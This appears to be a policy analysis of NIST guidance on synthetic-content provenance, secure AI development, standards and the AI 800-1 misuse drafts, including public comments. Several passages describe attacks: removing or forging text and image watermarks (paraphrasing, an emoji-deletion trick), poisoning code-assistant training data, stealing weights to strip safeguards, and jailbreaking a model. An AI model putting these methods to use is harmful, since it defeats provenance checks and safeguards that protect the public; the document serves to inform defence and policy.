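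Watermarks are harder to hide in text than in images because readers notice a changed word more easily than a changed pixel. One well-known method adds the watermark as a language model generates text. The model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from many candidates. Before each choice, the software uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists in a way that looks random, then makes the model more likely to choose a green token. A detector that has the rule can repeat the division and count the green tokens.

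If the two lists are equally long, a human writer who doesn't know them will use green tokens about half the time, so a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100, give or take seven. The chance that such a writer would reach 140 is less than one in ten million. In a text of 20 tokens, the same proportion is 14 green tokens, and a human writer would use at least that many about 6% of the time, which is far too often to justify accusing anyone.

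The method also works only when the model has more than one plausible next token. Almost any writer would continue "1 + 1 =" with the same token, so the method cannot influence the choice there.

#### Removing and forging them

Paraphrasing replaces many of the green tokens. NIST cites research in which repeated paraphrasing by another AI model cut detection to 20% for texts of about 225 words, though other work found that paraphrasing made only a slight difference beyond about 400 words. With less effort, a user can ask the model to scatter an emoji through its answer and then delete the emojis. Deleting them changes the preceding tokens that determined each division into green and red.

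An attacker can try to remove a watermark from an image by adding noise and then using AI to clean it up. Researchers have proved that this can defeat any watermark that keeps the image close, pixel by pixel, to an unmarked original. The proof does not cover watermarks built into the generation process, but attackers have removed some of those too when they had enough access to the detector or enough marked images to study.

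Forging a watermark may do more damage than removing one. In one study, attackers learned enough about a text watermark to imitate it with their own model, and detectors attributed the resulting text to someone else's model 80% of the time. An attacker can also insert a few abusive words into genuinely watermarked text. Most of the watermark survives, so the company behind the model appears responsible for the abuse.

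Watermarking is usually done by separate software that runs during or after generation, so an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch it off. NIST wanted more research on building watermarks into the model's weights.

If each developer keeps its detection method secret, someone who finds a suspicious image has to ask every developer in turn and trust their answers. Publishing the methods makes checking much easier, but it also lets a forger keep altering an image until the detector gives the wrong answer.

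In the draft, NIST wrote that stronger watermarks, such as cryptographic ones, were comparatively difficult to attack. In the final version, it reported that researchers had "consistently" found most current schemes vulnerable to removal, and it added a long passage on forgery. It left open how many malicious users would make the effort.

### Detectors that look for traces

Detectors that need no watermark or metadata look for signs a person might notice, such as a shadow falling the wrong way, or for statistical patterns a person would miss. For text, one pattern is how predictable the words are, because language models tend to produce likely ones.

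The draft listed some of these tools among the ways of tracking where text came from, but NIST moved them to the section on detection in the final version. The distinction matters because tracking methods record something about the content's history, while these tools produce only an educated guess.

The guesses vary widely in quality. These are results that NIST quoted from studies published up to 2024:

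| Material | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| Images from a generator the detector was not trained on | 61% to 70% correct in one study, 50% to 62% in another |
| Video | 62% to 99% correct |
| Audio | 50% to well above 90% correct |
| Short texts | Little better than chance |
| Texts of about 750 words | About a 90% chance of scoring a random AI text above a random human one |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. The low results for images are also the more realistic ones, because people who check a suspicious picture rarely know which generator produced it. Both detectors and generators have changed since, so the exact figures are out of date. Still, NIST's description of a "constant cat-and-mouse game" gives little reason to expect detectors to stay ahead of generators for long.

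Even a good detector of AI-written text can do a lot of harm. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The detector catches 90 of those but also flags 5% of the other 900, so 45 of the 135 students it flags are innocent, or one in three. Students writing in a second language may be at greatest risk, since detectors have flagged their English more often. NIST mentions students who have been wrongly accused because of detectors, and notes that some experts prefer to judge a detector by how much it catches while keeping false alarms extremely rare. That is surely the right measure for any use that involves punishing people.

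People do not reliably identify AI-generated text. In one study, experienced chatbot users correctly identified AI answers 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the language and subject. In other studies, people did no better than chance.

### What a label can tell people

All three techniques produce machine-readable information, which somebody has to turn into a label that people understand. NIST only touched on this in the draft, mostly by listing kinds of label. In the final version, it gave labeling its own section and admitted that industry, civil society and academics had not agreed on how to design labels or how well they work.

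A label that describes how an image was made serves a different purpose from one that warns of harm. "AI-generated" is an accurate label for a harmless cartoon, but it may not apply to a genuine photograph cropped to hide the person holding a gun. NIST warned that people sometimes assume synthetic content is deceptive and authentic content is harmless, and that labels based on this assumption would probably fail.

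In an experiment NIST cites, provenance information made people trust manipulated media less, as intended. But when the researchers marked the information as incomplete or falsified, people trusted the media less than if they had seen no provenance information, even when the media were not deceptive. A platform that deletes part of a record could therefore unintentionally make a genuine photograph look fake.

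NIST also removed a useful warning from this discussion. The draft said that people with disabilities or limited language skills who regularly use AI to help them write could face discrimination if platforms labelled their work as AI-generated. The final version keeps only the general point that people mistrust synthetic content and no longer identifies who might suffer.

### Copyright and creators

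The final version was less favorable to the music associations than the draft. In the draft, NIST listed "intellectual property and copyright issues" among the harms of synthetic content, named asserting ownership as one purpose of the techniques, and suggested watermarks as a way to protect intellectual property. NIST removed all three passages from the final version, which still mentions that a watermark can contain ownership details but no longer treats copyright as a problem to address.

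This resembles the change in the generative AI profile, where NIST dropped its advice to train on licensed or open-source data. One possible explanation is that AI developers lobbied successfully. Another is that Biden's instructions on synthetic content covered authentication, labelling, detection and sexual abuse material but not copyright, so NIST may just have been returning to what he had asked for.

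### Sexual abuse imagery

The report also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images. Labels do little for the victims, because a person whose face appears in such an image is humiliated even if everyone knows it is fake. NIST added that abusers might label images of real children "AI-generated" to make the police less likely to investigate or to identify the victims.

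The other safeguards come at different stages. Developers can remove abusive images from the training data, block certain requests, and check each image before the user receives it. Platforms can share fingerprints of known images so that each of them can block copies. (A missing "not" in the final version makes NIST claim that fingerprinting "will prevent all harms", which it plainly did not intend.)

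Child sexual abuse material is hard to remove from training data. The makers of LAION-5B, a widely used collection of images from the internet, tried to remove harmful content, but researchers still found real abuse material in it. Even removing all of it might not be enough, because a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content separately may be able to combine them.

Images of adults present a further problem because a filter can recognise nudity but usually cannot tell whether the person consented to the picture. Platforms currently depend mainly on victims to report non-consensual images, and NIST wanted research on ways to relieve them of this burden.

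Testing also carries legal risk, because a company that checks whether its model can produce child abuse images might produce one, which is generally illegal. NIST noted that companies had no immunity for such tests. They could instead test separately whether a model can generate adult sexual content, realistic children and new combinations of other concepts, and infer from the results whether it could produce abuse images, though nobody yet knew how reliable that inference would be.

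NIST also changed the term "synthetic" abuse material to "AI-generated" abuse material, explaining that practitioners had adopted the second term. Thorn and the other child-protection groups may have suggested the change, but NIST did not name any of them.

### AI tasks for secure software development

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, published in February 2022, sets out good practice for anyone who makes software. It covers preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing it securely, and responding to flaws found later. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) keeps that structure and adds material specific to AI. It is a supplement, so a company has to use it alongside the original.

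AI needs the supplement because training data determines much of a model's behavior, as programmers' instructions do in ordinary software. An attacker who can change the data may be able to change that behavior without touching the code. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* quotes NIST's admission that developing AI is "still much more of an art than an exact science".

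One of the added tasks is to examine data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before training a model on it. For example, if a company trains a programming assistant on code from public websites, an attacker could publish hundreds of files with the same hidden security flaw, hoping the assistant will learn to reproduce it. The company might look for suspicious repetition, or compare the files with fingerprints it took when it collected them.

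Another task is to protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training, from unauthorised access and changes. The original framework already called for companies to protect their code. But a thief who copies a large model's weights gets most of what the developer paid to create, and can also remove the model's safeguards.

#### The duties of a buyer

NIST intended the supplement for companies that produce models, companies that build products on those models, and organisations that buy the products. A model developer can do both example tasks. A company that adapts someone else's model can check the data it adds, but not the data the original developer used. A hospital that buys the product can do neither task, though it can ask the vendor for evidence or require the tasks in the contract.

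As in the generative AI profile, NIST left buyers to work out which parts apply to them. A separate list of questions to ask vendors would have helped, although vendors with a strong market position can refuse to answer.

#### Who had a stake in the scope

NIST (2024) lists at least 25 submissions on the draft. Commenters included large developers and software companies such as Google, IBM, OpenAI and Oracle; security firms such as HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Noma Security and Kaspersky; and BSA, the Information Technology Industry Council, OpenPolicy (2024) and M3AAWG.

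These groups had different interests in how much the supplement covered. A company like IBM already has its own security procedures and would have to compare them with each new task. HiddenLayer and Protect AI sell products for securing AI models, so a longer list of tasks could bring them customers. Booth and colleagues limited the supplement to developing models and building them into other software, and left out how to operate AI systems after release. That keeps it consistent with the original framework, but a buyer who needs advice on running a model safely must find it elsewhere.

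According to Tech Policy Press, the final version reflects a NIST workshop held in January 2024 and feedback from people who work on generative AI. The workshop came before the draft, so it cannot explain any difference between the draft and the final version. The description of the feedback is too general to link it to a company or a task.

### The plan for global standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as recording where a photograph came from. In the United States, private bodies write most standards. Companies play a large part in these bodies, and the government is usually one member among many. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5) described how American officials should work with these bodies and with other countries.

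NIST credited comments most clearly for this draft, which it revised "based on the 57 comments received" and on a discussion with the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the group of outside organisations it had begun recruiting in 2023 (NIST, 2024). NIST did not connect the revision to any particular comment. Consortium members who had also commented could have been heard twice.

#### How soon to set standards

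The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that coordinates US standards work, responded on behalf of what it called the standards community. According to ANSI (2024), NIST asked in the draft which topics were urgent and treated some as ready for standardisation, including ways to make people aware of where digital content comes from.

NIST warned in its own work on synthetic content that nobody had fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. These are reasons to hesitate over standards, but waiting has a drawback too, because a watermark that only its maker can detect is of little use to the public. It is probably best to standardize the metadata format first, since that mainly requires companies to agree, and to leave watermarks until researchers know which ones survive an attack.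 If a committee chooses a weak watermark too early, everyone could be using it for years.

#### Who takes part

NIST's list of commenters includes at least eight trade associations, among them Business Roundtable, SIIA, the telecommunications groups CTIA and USTelecom, and TechNet (2024), a network of technology executives. The privacy groups EPIC and the World Privacy Forum also commented, and Tennessee's attorney general filed again with 13 other states.

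Standards committees are likely to be less balanced than this. An advocacy group can write a comment in a few days, but following a committee can take years of meetings, often abroad. A company can charge that expense to the product it hopes to sell. When industry leads, the people writing a standard know whether they can build it, but others affected by it, such as freelance photographers or small software firms, may not take part. The government could pay for some of them to attend, which seems a better use of its influence than trying to direct the committees.

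The same problem exists between countries. NIST prepared the plan with help from the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). USAID's work in poorer countries might have helped experts there take part, but the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

### The documents after the revocation

After NIST published its plan for global standards, Commerce had 180 days to report to the president on what it had done, and NIST had promised an implementation plan covering the same period. The deadline for the report was 22 January 2025, but Trump revoked Biden's order two days earlier, so the report was no longer required.

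*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* survived, and a new edition (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) appeared in April 2025 with what NIST describes as "minor editorial updates". It still mentions the 57 comments. NIST also kept the report on synthetic content in its catalogue, where it credits the report to Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues (2024). The catalogue entry, last updated in February 2026, still lists the 2024 version as the one to cite.

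## The first draft on misuse of foundation models and the objections to it

On 26 July 2024, the day NIST finished the generative AI profile, the AI Safety Institute released the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Unlike the profile, the draft covered only deliberate misuse, and the institute wrote it mainly for companies that train very large models.

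The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed the misuses its draft covered: developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, deceiving people, and generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It left out accidents, bias, discrimination and hallucination.

### Seven objectives for the initial developer

The institute focused on a model's "initial developer", the company that first trains it, because that company has the most control over what the model can do, who gets access and what safeguards it has. A cloud company that runs the model for the developer would share some of the responsibility.

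| Objective | What the developer would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate potential misuse risk | List who might misuse the planned model, and estimate how capable it will be |
| 2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Decide how much risk is unacceptable and plan the safeguards |
| 3. Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model, and hold off developing it if the protection is inadequate |
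| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test the model's abilities and have red teams attack its safeguards |
| 5. Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deployment | Release the model only if the risk is within the company's limit |
| 6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Watch for misuse, respond to incidents and protect people who report problems |
| 7. Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Publish regular reports and share information about incidents |

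Each objective has two to five practices, 21 in all. Under each practice, the institute gave recommendations for doing it well and listed documentation that would show outsiders whether the company had done it. Practice 6.4, for example, is to provide "safe harbors" for outside safety researchers. The institute recommended that the company publish a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts. The documentation is a summary of that promise and a description of how researchers can get versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

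A company could use a different practice if it explained why its own was at least as effective.

### From a threat profile to a release decision

Suppose a company planning a new language model worries that it could be used for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Under Practice 1.1, the company writes a threat profile that names a capability (finding and exploiting software flaws), an actor (a gang with one competent programmer) and a task (locking hospital records). It might also ask outside experts which threats it has missed.

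Under Practice 1.2, the company estimates how much the model would help the gang compared with the tools the gang already has, including other AI models. If the gang could attack 10 hospitals a year with existing tools and 14 with an unprotected copy of the new model, the model adds four attacks. The company also considers how often gangs would attempt such attacks, and whether something outside the model, such as the hospitals' backups, would prevent the harm.

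The estimate of four assumes that the model will be good at finding flaws, but the company has not built it yet. Under Practice 1.3, the company forecasts the model's abilities from those of similar models already tested. If the forecast is uncertain, the company can test the new model repeatedly during training.

Under Practice 2.1, the company weighs the possible harm against the benefits, since a model that finds flaws can also help hospitals repair them, and decides that more than two additional attacks a year would be unacceptable.

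The company then has to consider theft, because a stolen copy would have no effective safeguards. If it cannot protect the model well enough, the institute advises changing or halting development.

Once the model exists, the company measures its abilities and has a red team try to misuse it. The institute recommended outside experts who are "meaningfully independent" of the developer and have no conflicting incentives. This recommendation is close to what Apollo Research asked for in February and stricter than the advice in the generative AI profile.

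Finally, the company compares ways of releasing the model. If customers use it through an API, sending requests to the company's servers, the company can block suspicious requests and ban users, so it estimates that this release would add one attack a year. If it publishes the weights, the gang can remove the safeguards, so the estimate is four again. Under Practice 5.3, the company can offer the API but should change, delay or cancel the release of the weights. The institute also suggested leaving a margin of safety, because criminals may later find ways around the safeguards.

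These numbers are invented, and a real company would struggle to produce them. The company in the example also chose its own limit. If it had chosen five additional attacks instead of two, it could have published the weights and still followed the guidance.

### What the institute conceded about the science

The U.S. AI Safety Institute began the draft by listing seven difficulties in measuring misuse risk, several of which directly affect the ransomware example. A model's performance on one task may not reliably predict its performance on another, even when the tasks seem related. A cheap test may suggest a dangerous ability that the model does not show under more realistic conditions.

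More training data, computing power or parameters often improve a model, but the institute said it was uncertain how they relate to any particular risk. That makes the forecast in Practice 1.3 unreliable. Methods for testing safeguards were also new, so the company would have little basis for its estimate that an API release adds only one attack.

Even an accurate measurement of a model's abilities may be of little use in estimating harm, because someone who learns how to make a weapon may still be unable to get the materials and equipment. Red teams also cannot fully imitate attackers, who may have more time or rarer expertise, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical.

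### Who commented

The formal notice, U.S. AI Safety Institute (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on 8 August, about a month before the comment deadline.

Many commenters began with praise. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called the draft a significant step, and Stanford University researchers supported it overall in Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024). In its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), the trade association SIIA called the draft a productive first step but recommended that the institute consult its consortium before releasing a final version.

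Developers commented partly through industry groups with different interests. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, which promotes open models, though its comments did not claim to represent any particular member. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and those companies mostly sold access to their best models without publishing the weights. Frontier Model Forum (2024) asked the institute to distinguish models from systems, which also include the software around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

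### Which harms and which models

The privacy group EPIC (2024) argued that bias and other social risks of AI are misuse risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society argued this more fully in their comment, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). They pointed out that people can deliberately use a model to discriminate or spread falsehoods. In one study they cited, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards and got it to respond to a request for a video game that rewarded violence against minorities.

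They also argued that developers cannot manage the listed harms properly without considering bias. Automated filters for training data, for instance, often remove a disproportionate number of images of LGBTQ+ people. A filter against non-consensual intimate images could do the same.

The argument about deliberate discrimination is hard to rebut, because such discrimination fits the institute's definition of misuse risk. The case for covering unintended bias in the guidance is less clear, since NIST already addressed it in the generative AI profile.

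In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI accepted the draft's focus on misuse but wanted future guidance on accidents and misalignment.

Developers also needed to know whether the guidance applied to them. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) of GovAI, commenting in a personal capacity, estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the order's conditions on size and self-supervised training. About 120 remained after they excluded narrow models, such as those trained only on biological data. They thought few if any of these posed serious risks, but worried that the vague definition would make some companies too cautious. They suggested listing examples of models that probably did or did not meet the definition. They also wanted the institute to say that parts of the guidance might suit specialised biological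 design tools, which can be dangerous without being general-purpose.

### Marginal risk

In the ransomware example, the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to existing tools, is the four additional attacks, not all 14.

The AI Alliance wanted the institute to adopt marginal risk explicitly as its standard. It cited a 30 July 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency. NTIA had argued that comparing models with the alternatives helps avoid unduly strict limits on open-weight models when other systems have a similar balance of risks and benefits. SIIA also cited NTIA, and Jung (2024), commenting for the think tank TechFreedom, began with NTIA's analysis.

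There is a good case for the comparison because, without it, a company might spend a lot of money stopping a model from repeating facts that anyone can find in a library. OpenAI's experiment with biology experts and students used a comparison group for the same reason.

But the AI Alliance somewhat overstated how much the institute had ignored this. The institute had already told companies to compare a model with the other tools available to an attacker (Practice 1.2) and to weigh benefits against risks (Practice 2.1). The AI Alliance objected that Practice 5.2 "mandates" safeguards without considering marginal risk, but the guidance was voluntary and the practice called for safeguards proportionate to the risk. A fairer criticism is that the institute did not define marginal risk in its glossary or repeat the comparison when it discussed deployment.

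The standard can also miss a gradual increase in risk if the existing tools include earlier AI models. Suppose each new model makes attackers 10% more effective than the last one did. Each release looks like a small change, but after five releases attackers are 61% more effective than at the start. Comparing each model with the tools available in a fixed year would show the total increase, but it would also hold a developer responsible for help that its competitors had already made available.

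### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, see what people do with their copies, or stop them from removing the safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged this in the draft, but several of the practices it recommended still depended on the developer keeping some control.

The AI Alliance argued that Objectives 5 and 6 placed a disproportionate burden on open-weight models. SIIA said Objective 5 would be extremely difficult for any developer to meet and perhaps impossible for developers of open models. It also predicted that people would expect developers to reduce the chance of harm to zero, though the institute had asked them only to stay within their own limits.

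Both groups emphasised the benefits of open models. Outside researchers can study them and look for flaws, businesses can use them without sending data to another company, and smaller developers can build on them instead of depending on a few large suppliers. NTIA had concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights at that time, but should monitor the risks and be ready to act.

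Stanford HAI wanted the institute to state explicitly that the guidance should not discourage open release unless there was evidence of marginal risk. Omaar, of the Center for Data Innovation, asked for guidelines suited to both open and closed models.

Schuett and colleagues also wanted different treatment for open models, but part of their proposal was stricter. They agreed that open models had significant benefits but wanted developers to consider alternatives to publishing the weights, and to assess highly capable models more thoroughly before publishing their weights. They also thought developers should not publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones.

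The institute had made some allowance for open models. It recommended monitoring "where possible", and suggested that developers look for other signs of misuse when they could not watch users directly. It also advised developers who could not withdraw a model to use what they learned about its misuse in deciding what to develop and release next. These adjustments are sensible, but they do nothing about the copies already in circulation, so assessment before release matters more for an open model than for one the developer can switch off.

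The rule against publishing the most capable model is harder to judge. No existing tool matches such a model, so its marginal risk is especially uncertain. But the rule would prevent open models from ever taking the lead, and outside researchers would need a company's permission to study the most advanced models. Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how dangerous the best models are, which the tests could not yet reliably establish.

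### Who else should be responsible

The AI Alliance described how a business turns someone else's model into a product. The business decides what the product is for, chooses a model, collects data, adapts the model, tests the result, and monitors it in use. Each step can create or reduce risk, and the original developer may have no part in any of them. The same model might summarise lunch menus for one customer and terrorist threats for another. The AI Alliance wanted the institute either to cover everyone involved or to ask developers to deal only with the risks they were best placed to reduce.

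SIIA also wanted guidance for the whole supply chain. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Omaar, 2024) distinguished predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots.

The lunch-menu example works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A restaurant that adapts a model can check its summaries for mistakes, but a criminal who downloads the same model is both the deployer and the user, and will not carry out the deployer's safety checks. The initial developer may then be the only responsible party who can guard against misuse, and only before release.

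CDT and Data & Society cited research showing that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safeguards. For example, a bank could adapt a model to answer customers' questions and unknowingly make it more likely to help fraudsters. The two groups wanted developers to warn their customers about this risk and point them to suitable tests and safeguards, as Meta and Google had done for some of their open models.

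Schuett and colleagues wanted to keep the focus on developers but add advice on working with others. They suggested that developers give businesses using their models a way to report misuse, consider limiting how those businesses could modify the models, and favour cloud companies that check who is renting computers for large training runs. That January, BIS had proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

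### Practices without a tested method

SIIA noted that the institute admitted in the draft's opening pages that many methods were new or unreliable, but went on to recommend practices that depended on them. SIIA proposed that the institute provide technical guidance for each practice and label a practice "aspirational" where no guidance existed. The institute had used that word for its objectives but not for its practices.

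Colorado had already referred to NIST's work in its AI law, and SIIA worried that another state could turn a voluntary practice in the guidance into a requirement before anyone knew how to meet it. The AI Alliance similarly wanted the institute to recommend research into safety methods rather than assume that developers already had them.

MIRI (2024), which was much more worried about AI than either trade group, also wanted the institute to be franker. It called the draft's language overly optimistic and warned that it might suggest more safety than developers could achieve. It asked the institute to separate what was possible now from what the institute hoped for later.

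The two sides could have accepted similar wording and drawn opposite conclusions from it. If nobody can reliably test a safeguard, a trade association may conclude that expecting the test is unfair. But the institute also recommended that companies have reliable evidence that a safeguard works before depending on it to prevent serious misuse, so a company without such evidence should delay a dangerous model or not develop it. An "aspirational" label would reflect the state of the science more accurately, but it could also give companies an excuse to skip the test and release the model anyway.

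Other commenters focused on improving the tests. CDT and Data & Society wanted red teams to include people who understood each harm, such as public health experts for biological weapons. They warned against making teams too narrow, because specialists in sophisticated cyberattacks might overlook simple phishing. They also wanted red teams to know the common tricks for bypassing safeguards, and to test a model with the same filters and tools it would have when deployed.

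Stanford HAI advised treating test results as the minimum of what a model can do. In one study it cited, changing only the format of the questions shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A company that tests a single format could therefore badly underestimate what the model can do.

### How much to disclose

In Practice 7.1, the institute asked companies to publish regular reports on their tests, safeguards and relevant training data. Companies could leave out details that would endanger the public or make the safeguards ineffective.

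SIIA thought these exceptions were too vague. It warned that a description of a model's risks and defences could become a "roadmap" for attackers, and that companies might delay or abandon releases for fear of legal liability. These concerns deserve different answers, because keeping a bomb-making test secret protects the public, while hiding a failed test may protect only the company.

Stanford HAI wanted companies to disclose more about their evaluations. The AI Safety Institute had asked them to give enough detail for others to repeat the evaluations, but Stanford HAI thought companies would interpret this in different ways. It wanted the institute to list what they should report, such as the prompts, the settings and how they had prepared the data. It cited a May 2024 index in which only three of 14 major developers had evaluations for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce.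 Stanford HAI suggested that companies release part of the material if they could not publish everything, such as the code that turns test questions into prompts.

Stanford HAI considered letting outsiders design their own tests more valuable than repeating a company's test, because outsiders can look for problems the company did not consider. It welcomed the safe harbor for researchers but wanted more detail, including what counts as good faith and how a researcher could appeal if a company closed their account.

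Schuett and colleagues proposed that a company publish a version of its safety evidence without trade secrets or dangerous details, and show fuller versions to evaluators, regulators or businesses that used the model. The company would also report some findings directly to the government. For example, if a model would make cyberattacks much easier, officials could strengthen defences before its release. This would address most of SIIA's concern about helping attackers, but less of its concern about liability, since regulators would see the fuller versions.

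Several commenters also wanted better information about misuse after release. Omaar asked for a way to report incidents, although the institute had already recommended in Practice 7.3 that companies send verified reports to incident databases. Stanford HAI wanted the institute to endorse a system for reporting harmful events, which regulators could use to track new risks. Schuett and colleagues wanted companies to report near misses too. They added that monitoring a model's answers might not be enough for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human instruction, because harm might appear only in what an agent does or in how several agents interact.

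### Who sets the limit, and in what terms

The institute let each company decide how much misuse risk was unacceptable. CDT and Data & Society wanted clearer guidance on how companies should weigh uncertain harms against uncertain benefits, and more openness about how they reached their decisions. The institute had already suggested that companies publish their limits, but a published limit would not explain why a company had chosen, for example, five additional attacks instead of two.

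Schuett and colleagues thought the institute should have based release decisions on capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as two additional attacks a year. A capability threshold specifies which safeguards a model needs once it can do certain things. In the ransomware example, the company might decide not to release a model that can break into a certain practice network without help until an independent red team has failed to get past the model's safeguards.

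Schuett and his colleagues preferred capability thresholds for release decisions because a company can test a model's abilities more reliably than it can predict crimes. Risk thresholds would still help the company decide which abilities should trigger which safeguards. In February, Schuett and two co-authors had accepted risk estimates as a basis for release decisions, but he and his colleagues now considered the estimates too unreliable to determine them.

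For the most capable models, they also wanted a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already prepare them. A safety case would require the ransomware company to explain why its tests justified the release, and what new evidence would change its mind. Schuett and colleagues would have required this only for models above the order's provisional threshold of computing power, and allowed lighter versions of other practices below it. (Their suggested wording for the draft accidentally describes the most capable models as those trained with less computing power than the threshold.)

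Capability thresholds are only as reliable as the tests used to apply them. Schuett and colleagues gave the example of a model that scores well on a benchmark of weapons knowledge because it has memorised the answers. A model may also have a dangerous ability that users cannot draw out or benefit from. Schuett and colleagues therefore wanted companies to check test results against other evidence, including studies of how much a model helps people with a task and monitoring of how people use it after release.

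## The second draft on misuse and what it changed

The AI Safety Institute released a second draft of its misuse guidance on 15 January 2025, four months after comments on the first draft closed. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) gave the public until 15 March to respond. The institute reworded all seven objectives and reduced the number of practices from 21 to 20. The appendices grew from two pages to 37. The new draft gave companies far more advice on how to measure misuse risk and more freedom to decide what to do about it. NIST did not mention this added freedom when it announced the changes.

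### The five changes NIST announced

NIST wrote that it had revised the draft to make it easier to use and to incorporate feedback from more than 70 experts. It listed five main changes: advice on evaluation methods, appendices on particular kinds of misuse, a clearer focus on marginal risk, better support for open models, and material on the rest of the supply chain.

NIST did not link any of the five changes to a commenter, and some may have come from staff who wanted a more usable document.

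#### Evaluation methods

In the first draft, the institute told developers to measure dangerous abilities but gave little detail about the kinds of tests they could use. It added Appendix C to the second draft, sorting tests by setting (for example, written questions, a computer on which the model can run programs, or a laboratory), grading method, and whether the model works alone or helps a person.

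The institute also explained how a test can relate to the misuse it stands in for. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could break into a bank's network. It could try the model on a real network with the owner's permission, on a safe imitation, on one step of the attack, on a task that needs similar skills, or on something much easier. The easy test costs less, and a model that fails it probably can't carry out the real attack. But passing it does little to show that the model can, so the company would then have to pay for a harder test.

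The main text became stricter about testing too. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had wanted developers to test systems that were "reasonably optimized" for the task. It now wanted them to maximise the model's performance by improving the prompts, adding software tools or fine-tuning. It also listed what a reproducible description of a test should include, such as the prompts, settings and data preparation. Stanford HAI had requested almost exactly this list.

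#### Marginal risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute had already told companies to compare a model with the tools attackers had, but without using the term "marginal risk". In the second draft, it used the term and limited the whole document to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". The institute cited NTIA's report on open-weight models, which the AI Alliance, SIIA and TechFreedom (2024) had all relied on. The Frontier Model Forum had asked for guidance consistent with that report.

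Because the statement is in the section on scope, a developer can now argue at any stage that its model adds nothing to what criminals already have. The institute still counted existing AI models as something criminals already have, so the problem of gradual increases remains.

The second draft also left some confusion about release decisions. In the objective on deployment, the institute told companies to assess "residual risk", the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A model could have high residual risk but low marginal risk if a competitor's model already offers criminals the same help. The statement of scope suggests that marginal risk should determine whether to release the model, but the institute did not say so in the practices on deployment.

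#### Open models

The changes for open models are scattered through the document. The institute told organisations to meet the objectives in a way "they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risks, and to consider how they had released a model when planning how to monitor it. It suggested that developers who publish weights set up a way to receive reports of misuse, and work with hosting platforms to deal with versions that people have distributed to make misuse easier.

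It also suggested offering a model through an API before publishing its weights. The developer can then see how people use the model while still able to withdraw it.

But the institute also removed some advice that mattered for open models. In the first draft's deployment practices, it had warned that publishing weights can severely limit a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. It had also told developers to look for other signs of misuse when attackers could run a model on their own computers. It cut both passages from the practices, though it still warned in an appendix that developers have few ways to reverse a release of weights.

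Omaar had asked for guidance suited to both open and closed models. The institute moved in that direction but did not write separate instructions for open models. It also did not include the statement Stanford HAI wanted, that the guidance should not discourage open release unless there is evidence of marginal risk.

#### The supply chain

In the first draft, the institute gave organisations other than the initial developer little more than a paragraph. In the second, it gave eight kinds of actor their own section:

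- Cloud companies can protect the weights of the models they store or run.
- Hosting platforms can set terms of service and watch for misuse.
- Businesses that adapt models or build products with them can use the developer's information as a starting point and add their own safeguards.
- App stores and other distribution platforms can monitor the applications they offer.
- Outside evaluators and auditors can check developers' work and help write standards for doing so.
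- Academic researchers can develop better tests and safeguards.
- Government agencies can study sensitive threats, enforce the law and strengthen society's defences.
- Users and the public can report incidents and flaws.

SIIA had complained that the first draft treated models as too uniform and neglected the full value chain. This section partly addresses the second complaint, but much of it refers readers to objectives written for developers. The institute advised businesses building on someone else's model to review all of these objectives "if necessary", which leaves a small company with a lot of guidance to sort through.

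The advice to cloud companies is also narrow. Researchers at GovAI had suggested that developers favour cloud providers that check who is renting computers for large training runs. The institute asked cloud companies to protect models from theft but did not mention checking customers.

### How the cyber appendix puts a number on risk

The remaining change NIST announced was to add two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyberattacks. In the cyberattack appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute showed how a company might calculate marginal risk.

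The company first groups attackers by motive and skill, because it can't predict what each one will do. It then considers three ways the model could help them. Automation lets the same people attempt more attacks. Attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Accessibility lets more people attempt attacks.

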